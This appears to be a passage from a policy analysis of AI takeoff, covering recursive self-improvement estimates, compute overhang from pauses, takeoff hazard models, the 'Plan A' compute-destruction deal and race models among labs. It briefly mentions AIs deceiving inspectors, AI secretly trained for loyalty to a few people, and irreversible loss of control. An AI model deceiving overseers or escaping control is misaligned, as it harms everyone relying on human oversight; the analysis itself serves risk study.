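Here *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is research effort. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra effort adds. Once AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and progress speeds up by itself if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

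Estimates of *r* from historical data in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the invented example above, a tenfold increase in speed, from 0.7 to 7, raises the chance of catastrophe per unit from 25% to 76%.

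These estimates of *r* are uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which progress would fade out. The data also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains credited to software may have depended on having more chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that many algorithmic improvements depend on large amounts of compute. An earlier study had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing improvements from small models and surveying other research, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. The rest seemed to appear only with more compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about an eighth as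 much compute as the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a more demanding level.

They then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Their largest test model had only 29 million weights, so this is a long extrapolation. They also left out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which has driven much of the progress since.

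If better algorithms help only at larger scale, a software-only jump is less likely, but unused compute becomes more dangerous. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Researchers usually equate capability with effective compute, *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Suppose capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T* instead. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up, so AI researchers on a fixed set of chips would stall. But if *A* is already at least ten times *T*, ten times the compute raises capability a hundredfold, not tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a less reassuring explanation for the historical pattern: researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute kept growing, and would have found others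 if it had not.

Compute may also limit research because experiments need it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as depending only on the compute used for experiments. It measures capability by time horizon, the time humans need for software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew at a steady rate. In the model, these trends imply that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's compute projections, AI that can do month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

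Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot show whether software alone could cause a jump, because it rules out that possibility by assumption. The results of their check on two families of models fit the theory, but they would also fit other theories. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, so the steady trend that the model started from has not lasted.

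Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI could accelerate its own development without growing numbers of people or chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index applies Ho and colleagues' method on a different scale. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, and its engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of roughly 9% a point, compounded, and the engineers probably overestimated it. The gain is well short of 15%, but it is an average over a period in which the gains were growing.

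The best direct evidence came two months later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which four METR researchers reported on eleven weeks inside the company. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

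The size of this effect is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

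Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to tell by how much. According to his account, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reached a more alarming conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that figure by November. They now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

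A doubling of speed falls short of a jump, and chips may still have contributed to it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If Anthropic made a similar shift, it drew on the stock overhang by moving busy chips to more valuable work, which a small training overhang would not have prevented.

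## What a pause would do to the overhang

A pause enlarges the overhang if chips and algorithms keep improving and funding keeps growing while developers are barred from using them to build better models. How much it adds depends on what the pause stops, and people who argue about "a pause" often mean different things. A government could cap only the size of training runs. It could halt all research that makes frontier models more capable but let companies keep selling existing models. Or it could halt that research and also stop the production of AI chips.

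### What keeps growing during a pause

| Input | Cap on the largest training runs | Halt to all capability research | Halt that also stops chip production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock of chips | Grows | Grows, perhaps more slowly | Stays level, then shrinks as chips wear out |
| Computing power per dollar | Improves | Improves | Improves only if chip research continues |
| Algorithms | Improve, except where they need large runs | Improve a little, mainly in running existing models cheaply | The same |
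| Money | Sales and investment continue | Sales continue, investment probably falls | Investment falls sharply |

A cap on the size of training runs is the least restrictive kind of pause. Researchers could keep looking for better algorithms with smaller runs, though probably more slowly, since Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements help only at large scale. Companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers, and they could use those chips for training as soon as the cap was lifted.

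The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes a simple way to enforce a halt to capability research by making companies spend all their compute on outside customers, which would leave none for frontier training. But people would still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company could generate training data before the halt and save it for later. The chip stock would also keep growing. Demand for tokens was outrunning supply in 2026, so companies would still have good reason to buy chips even with no new models to train.

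Stopping chip production freezes the stock of chips but does not remove the existing overhang. The freeze might also weaken with time. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the price of computing power has halved every two or three years since 1945. If a ban made hardware about ten times more expensive but chip research continued, a decade of progress could bring the price back to its original level.

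Ho and colleagues' capability scale, on which AI usually advances 0.55 units a year, gives a rough estimate of how much progress would be available at the end of a one-year pause. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold during the pause, using them would add about 0.15 units, or a little over three months of progress. A sixfold gain from better algorithms would add another 0.30 units, or six to seven months. A cap on training runs that didn't slow work on algorithms would therefore leave about ten months of progress available. Halting research as well would leave about three months, and also halting chip production would leave almost none. The figure for algorithms is very uncertain, and the calculation leaves out the boost that extra chips would give to AI systems doing AI research.

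### Whether progress catches up

Progress delayed by a pause need not arrive all at once when the pause ends. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman compared two simple cases. In the first, a developer that stops for a year resumes at its old rate and stays a year behind where it would have been. In the second, the developer catches up to where it would have been, so a year's progress arrives in a short burst. Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay somewhere in between but did not know where. By the estimates above, a halt to research is closer to the first case, and a cap on training runs alone could be close to the second.

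Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because they learn from each training run how to do the next. As AI Impacts points out, a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a developer that had done one of 10²⁷ operations a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and data that help to build the next model, and a pause interrupts this process. If catching up requires more chips than developers already have, they must also wait for new data centres, and larger ones take longer to build. This wait matters less if companies kept buying chips for their customers during the pause, since those chips would already be installed.

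A jump also requires the pause to end suddenly or developers to evade it. The pause could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it in alarm at a rival's progress. If the pause is stable and nobody can evade it, what developers could do with unused compute makes no difference.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for a technology that had improved steadily, stopped for some outside reason while its main input kept improving, and then jumped back to its old trend. He went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database with 135 entries and a collection of 21 case studies, and summed up his answer to the title's question as "No".

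The closest match was the land speed record. It did not change from 1939 to 1947 and barely rose until 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put a jet engine in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend before pausing again. Optical cables fit the pattern better on the graph, because progress stalled and then fully recovered, but the stall came from a technical difficulty (the next design needed three changes at once) rather than anything like a ban.

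Heninger offered several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA, and the rules that replaced the moratorium a year later were stricter than those in place before it. A ban also drives away investors quickly and researchers more slowly, and neither group may come back in full. Finally, a pause reduces demand for the input itself. AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, whereas racing cars accounted for so little of the demand for jet engines that the engines kept improving without them.

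This is good evidence against assuming a full catch-up. However, Heninger's last explanation, which fits a collapse of the AI industry, hardly fits a pause in which hundreds of millions of people keep using AI models and companies keep buying chips to run them. Outside interruptions of a fast-moving technology are also rare, so a search could easily find few examples of catch-up just because there were few pauses.

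One reader proposed interwar navies as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped battleship building, but aircraft kept improving, and by the reader's count American carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show a catch-up for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Some of the figures were also wrong by a factor of ten. A navy's size also depends mostly on government spending, and the United States was at war.

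The navies are therefore a poor example of overhang, but they suggest another danger. If rivals agree to pause and the agreement ends in a crisis, each may spend far more than it did before the pause. Progress could then be faster than the old trend even if little overhang had built up.

### Li Gan's model of a one-year pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models in unusual detail whether catching up is dangerous in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model follows one developer through takeoff, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, takeoff takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The developer spends half its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. Its total compute doubles every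 six months, even during a pause.

The speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. It also rises as AI gets better at doing the research, becoming ten times as fast by the end for the same compute. Progress is therefore slow for the first year, and the developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. The risk at any moment is:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

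*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each 0.69 added to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

If the developer waits a year before starting, its compute quadruples, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the old one. It can then retrace the full-speed path exactly, a year late, with one eighth of its compute. Under Gan's "learn-then-replay" rule, the developer spends all its compute on safety research for 12 months, then retraces the path while keeping the other seven eighths on safety.

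Under this rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2% if safety research is as productive as Gan's central case assumes. If safety research is only 69% as productive, the chance is 8%. This is the lowest productivity at which the rule keeps the hazard under Gan's ceiling of about 5% a month. Below 57%, no rule could meet that ceiling with only a year's delay. A serious drawback of the rule is that customers get no service for 30 months.

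In this case a growing stock of chips makes the pause safer, because the rule makes the developer use the extra compute for safety research instead of faster development. Gan also considers a developer that is free to catch up and resumes with its usual half of the larger total. This version assumes that safety research achieves nothing, to isolate the effect of timing. Even so, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Later pauses help less, and a pause that begins after about month 12.8 raises the risk.

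A useless pause followed by a rush can still lower risk. The developer spends the pause with a fairly harmless early model, then moves quickly through the dangerous later ones, which have less time to do damage. If it pauses late, it spends the year with a dangerous model instead. When safety research works, a pause can start later and still be worthwhile. In a version without compute growth, a short pause is worthwhile until about month 16, even if safety research gets only its usual share of compute.

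These figures are based on judgements rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay as an example. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess that careful regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are only 5–10%. The results also depend on what people learn from early models remaining useful for later ones. If half of that knowledge stops being useful during takeoff, learning first works much less well.

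The most important assumption for overhang is that step hazard is proportional to speed, so the exponent *a* in the previous section's formula is 1. If hazard rises more steeply than speed, a rush after the pause adds risk, and overhang becomes a concern again.

### The cost of catching up when speed is dangerous

The invented example from the previous section, with *a* = 2, *k* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, illustrates that case. Suppose developers normally gain one unit of capability a year. They pause for a year, which adds a state hazard of 0.1, and then either resume at the old speed of 1 or catch up at a speed of 2.

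Doubling the research speed is a reasonable guess. In Gan's scenario, a year's growth quadruples compute, which would double the speed if speed grows with the square root of compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports a separate estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times the compute would make AI-driven research about five times as fast. At that rate, 2.5-fold growth in chips would make it about 1.9 times as fast.

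| Path | Time to gain one unit | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pause, speed 1 | 12 months | 0.30 | 26% |
| One-year pause, then speed 1 | 24 months | 0.40 | 33% |
| One-year pause, then speed 2 | 18 months | 0.55 | 42% |
| One-year pause that halves later hazard, then speed 1 | 24 months | 0.25 | 22% |
| One-year pause that halves later hazard, then speed 2 | 18 months | 0.33 | 28% |
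| No pause, steady speed of 0.67 | 18 months | 0.28 | 25% |

In this example, a one-year pause is harmful if nobody learns anything during it, and more harmful if AI progress catches up afterwards. For the pause to break even with not pausing, the year's safety work has to cut later hazard by a third if progress resumes at its old speed, and by 56% if progress catches up. A pause can therefore still be worthwhile despite the overhang, but the safety work done during it has to achieve considerably more.

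Working steadily is less risky than pausing and then catching up to finish on the same date, even when the pause halves later hazard. The last row also leaves out any benefit from safety work in the six extra months. On these assumptions, a developer with a fixed amount of time to spare should spread it across the whole project. Under Gan's assumptions, it should use that time at the start to learn about safety, because the old speed is no more dangerous after a pause than before, and early safety knowledge reduces the risk of all later work.

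### Whether a pause is still worth having

People who favour a pause often reply that catch-up is a second-order effect, which would cancel the benefit only if it took away more useful time than the pause created. If catch-up erases four months of a one-year pause, a developer still reaches a given capability eight months later than it would have without the pause. And if AGI was going to arrive within the year, the pause gives everybody extra time.

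In Gan's scenario, a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start and then uses its usual share of the larger compute stock finishes takeoff only 5.2 months late, because its takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18. In Hadshar and Lintz's terms, the pause trades about seven months during takeoff for 12 months before it, so it does net harm only if a month during takeoff is worth more than about 1.8 times a month before. Someone who puts that ratio at ten would reject the pause. But this pause comes when AI can already do all of a company's programming, so the months it gains should be nearly as useful for safety work as the first months of takeoff. A pause in 2023 would have gained months when models were much weaker.

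This is a reason to pause late, and Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper weighs the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, against its potential benefits for people now alive, who will otherwise age and die. Under many settings of the paper's models, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good, and the paper lists a compute overhang as one way a pause could backfire.

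The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. The analysis often finds a high chance of catastrophe worth accepting. That is easier to defend if one counts only people now alive, who would otherwise die of old age, than if one also counts everyone who might live later. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances.

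The advantage of waiting may also be small. When Gan compared starting dates, an immediate pause was best if safety research stayed equally productive throughout takeoff. A later start was clearly better only if stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge also faded. In that case, the best time to start was month 9.2, with a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Stopping late also leaves little room for error. If a government planned to stop in month nine but didn't agree to do so until month 15, it would face a far more dangerous model, and half the capability gains of takeoff would already have been made.

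### Ending a pause gradually

The simplest remedy is to avoid lifting all the limits at once. Stein-Perlman advised anyone designing a cap on training runs to consider from the start how it would end, and suggested a cap that rises gradually, or safety audits of each large run, instead of a cap that simply expires.

The AI Futures Project proposes a more detailed sequence of steps for the United States, in which a full pause is only a stopgap. Companies could then resume training, but would have to devote minimum shares of their compute to outside customers and published safety research, for example 70% and 25%. Alternatively, they would have to use models at least nine months old for AI research. Eventually, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would cap it at, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. With the minimum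 compute shares, chips could keep accumulating during the pause without all of them going into faster research when it ended.

Slow release also carries risk, because it means spending longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, holding capability research to 7.7% of compute delays the end of takeoff by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Restricting researchers to older models raises it by 16.8 points, because that slows progress most near the end of takeoff. Across ten versions in which safety research works to some degree, holding capability research to a fixed share of compute lowers the risk by 15 to 71 points.

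A pause might also be hard to end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump people can foresee when it ends, and the more reluctant they will be to allow that jump. They might keep extending the pause, or lift it very slowly. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, for example, was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every reactor. The essay treats an indefinite pause as a danger because, it argues, a very long pause would require something like a global police state. But someone who mainly fears a sudden jump would find people's reluctance to allow one reassuring.

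### Limiting chips or threatening to destroy them

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) contains the longest pause that anyone has planned in detail. In its recommended scenario, "Plan A", the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centres and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, they set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the best human minds. Kokotajlo and Larsen, two of the scenario's six authors, told Axios that a slower approach would give society time to prepare, with the last stretch taking perhaps a decade instead of a year.

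Plan A gets most of its capability gains from more compute rather than better algorithms, so the chip stock keeps growing. Forethought estimates that it will grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If ten times the compute makes AI-driven research five times as fast, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033, or a day in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, and anyone who broke the deal could adopt them all immediately.

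How bad this is depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, speeding it up makes little difference. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented one, and the risk was only 10%, the deal could create the danger it was meant to avert.

Plan A's solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". The US and China would each put their data centres where the other could destroy them, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded permission from the other country. If one country broke the deal, the other would cut off permission and destroy the data centres. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this applies to compute built after the deal, so if the deal collapsed,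 the world would in principle return to roughly the amount of compute it had when the deal began.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors would have to detect cheating almost at once, since a delay of several days could give the cheat time to finish an intelligence explosion, and millions of capable AIs might be trying to deceive them. The other side would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheat could defend them or copy its new models elsewhere. The hardest condition to meet is that it would have to be willing to attack. Nuclear deterrence works by making each side afraid to strike, but here the victim of cheating would have to strike first, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and much of an economy that by then depended on robots, or the cheat could soon rebuild. A president who had come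 to doubt the danger of AI might well hesitate for a few days, which could be too long to stop the cheat.

Forethought suggests handing the decision to very reliable AI systems that would attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy most of the world's computing power. The countries would also have to trust AI with the kind of decision that the deal was meant to leave to humans for longer.

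Limiting chip production avoids most of these problems because it stops the overhang from growing. Forethought leans towards banning new chips and chip factories at the start and letting capability rise slowly through better software. One drawback is that secret projects would benefit from better algorithms, which leak more easily than data centres. Another is that a compute shortage would push developers towards more efficient models whose reasoning people cannot read, whereas with plenty of compute they can get more capability from large models that reason in readable text.

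Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but its reason for limiting chips first is persuasive. If better software turns out to be the more dangerous route, countries can lift the limit and build more data centres, although that takes time. If they build the data centres first and then cannot police them, somebody will have to persuade the owners to tear them down.

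## How the number of competing developers affects the risk

Plan A needs only two governments to monitor each other, and each additional party would make cheating harder to detect. Hadshar and Lintz reasoned similarly about companies in 2023, taking the small number of frontier labs as a reason to expect coordination. But having fewer frontier developers also leaves a very powerful technology in fewer hands, so it could reduce the risk of failed coordination while increasing the risk from concentrated power.

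### Companies, countries and AI systems

People call the AI landscape "multipolar" when several companies have comparable frontier models, when several countries do, or when many AI systems of similar power are running at once. One of these can be true without the others. If the US government merged all the American labs, there would be fewer companies but still two countries competing. A company that runs a million copies of its best model is running many AI systems, but they all have the same flaws and the same owner.

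An argument that holds for companies may therefore fail for countries. A government can impose the same safety rules on every company in its territory, but nobody can impose them on both the United States and China. A country that loses the race might also fall under another's control, whereas a company would lose profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) accounts for that possibility in its model of a race between countries. Each government either pauses completely or races at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the paper argues that self-interest could still lead both to pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would leave less time for alignment work and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

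Most of the formal work on AI races is about companies.

### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

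Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. By cutting its safety by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a higher chance of causing a disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

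*s* × *e* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Each extra team makes them all less careful, because a team that will probably lose risks little by being reckless.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. With μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
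| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities adds risk here because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

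More teams can occasionally make things safer. With μ = 6, *e* = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The model's most questionable assumption is that any team can be completely safe if it accepts being slower. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny this, since they think nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe at any speed. If they are right, even a developer with no competitors would be very dangerous.

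People who are behind seem to behave somewhat as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simplified race chose unsafe development partly to recover from a disadvantage and partly in response to what their opponents had done. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices once these factors were taken into account. A game is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that the gaps between competitors may matter as much as their number.

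Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add a limit on resources, which firms must divide between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

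In this model, extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they can make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A new competitor can also help if it is careful enough. For example, a government-backed project that put safety first could lead private firms to take more care.

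### How much each extra lab adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the takeoff model described earlier to several labs at once. Each lab chooses how much of its compute goes into capability research. Finishing early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab accepts another month of delay only if slowing down cuts the total hazard by at least this much per month:

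*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the damage its speed causes. The second term grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's example, the threshold is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, none would lose ground, and a cut of 0.25% would be enough.

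| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed the risk in the row for three racing labs, carrying it over from the single-developer model and choosing κ to fit it. The results are the differences between the rows, which depend on that assumed risk. If three racing labs instead carry a 25% risk, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction than in the table.

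In the model, risk rises with the number of labs only because of incentives, since the industry's hazard at any given research share does not depend on how many labs there are. Gan also tried a version in which each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own. Labs may then slow down as more join, but in every case Gan calculated, total risk still rose as the number of labs went from one to five.

According to Gan, a race needs secrecy as well as rivals. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule, regardless of how many labs there were. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

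### Whether competitors can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered, and Amodei agreed. If they meant it, the obstacle to a pause is that neither wants to stop alone.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any government making them. Each firm can change its speed at any moment and sees what the other does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and there is danger only while the more capable firm is ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard of racing:

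- Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), the firms race.
- Above (1 − *g*) × α, racing all the time is no longer stable, but pacing is.
- In between, either can happen.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own.

So firms may restrain themselves *because* the danger is great, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes. This is only partly reassuring, since the firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they could accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

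The two models also differ in how information about rivals affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to choose a lower one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can respond to what it sees, and it can go slowly more safely when it knows its rival is doing the same. If firms can hide new models until they deploy them, they gain more from cheating, and in part of the middle range they keep to the slow pace only if the delay before deployment is short.

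In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that choose only when to stop for good. In the model, the danger ends once every firm has stopped. If firms can immediately see when others stop, none of them goes past a certain limit, though they may go further than a monopolist would. This argument works for any number of firms.

Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop can change the result completely, and better monitoring can then make matters worse before it makes them better. In one of the paper's examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other would ever be willing to stop. If the model's unit of time is a year and it takes three years on average to learn that a rival has stopped, both may still stop together. If it takes one year, each does better to wait and see whether the other stops, so neither ever does. If it takes six months,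 stopping first can be worthwhile because a willing rival would soon follow.

Fudenberg and Koh's models each have only two firms, but they suggest the best reason for wanting few developers, which is that developers must trust each other to stop. Two developers form one pair that must trust each other, five form ten pairs, and ten form 45. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, a developer with four rivals can be 66% confident that all of them are willing, while one with nine rivals can be only 39% confident.

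In September 2026, a small group of six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits. But the accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not weaken the incentive to race.

### Adding up the chances of an accident

Another argument for having few developers applies even if they do not race. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is:

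1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5%, the total risk is 5% for one developer, 14% for three and 40% for ten. To keep the total at 5%, each of three developers would have to cut its own risk to 1.7%, and each of ten to 0.5%. If racing instead raised each developer's risk to 10%, the total for three would be 27%.

The calculation is only as accurate as the count of developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. With *n* = 72, the formula gives a risk of over 97%, which is absurd as a forecast because most of those programmes never had the compute to build anything dangerous.

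Even if the count of developers is right, their failures may not be independent. Frontier developers train similar models by similar methods, so they could all make the same mistake. If a shared flaw accounted for about half of each developer's 5% risk, ten developers would carry a total risk of 24% instead of 40%. If it accounted for all of the 5%, the total would stay at 5% however many developers there were.

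The formula also counts every developer's chance of failure. If the first very powerful AI determines what happens afterwards, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the risk from the developer who builds it matters. Extra rivals then do harm by making that developer less careful, but the formula would attribute the harm to the rivals' own chances of failure.

Finally, developers would learn from a serious accident at another developer if people survived it, and *p* would fall. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may even delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience, but that they are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. So although shared methods may keep the risks from adding up, they may also make each risk larger.

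### What several developers can protect against

The main reason to have more than one developer is that a single developer could seize power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how rivals make this harder. A monopolist could keep its best models for itself, but a company with competitors has to sell them to keep its customers, which gives the rest of the world access to powerful AI. Rivals also employ people skilled enough to notice wrongdoing, such as a developer secretly training its AI to be loyal to a few individuals.

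This protection lasts only while the rivals are roughly equal. Near the end of takeoff in Gan's model, progress is so fast that a rival three months behind might be unable to restrain the leader. Companies in the same country may also be unable or unwilling to resist their own government. If a president controlled all of them, five companies would offer little more protection than one.

Having several developers also means that the world does not depend on one. If a company's models turn out to be faulty or its leaders reckless, customers and governments can switch to another. This protects them from losing a service, but not from an AI that causes irreversible harm, and each extra developer adds another chance of that happening.

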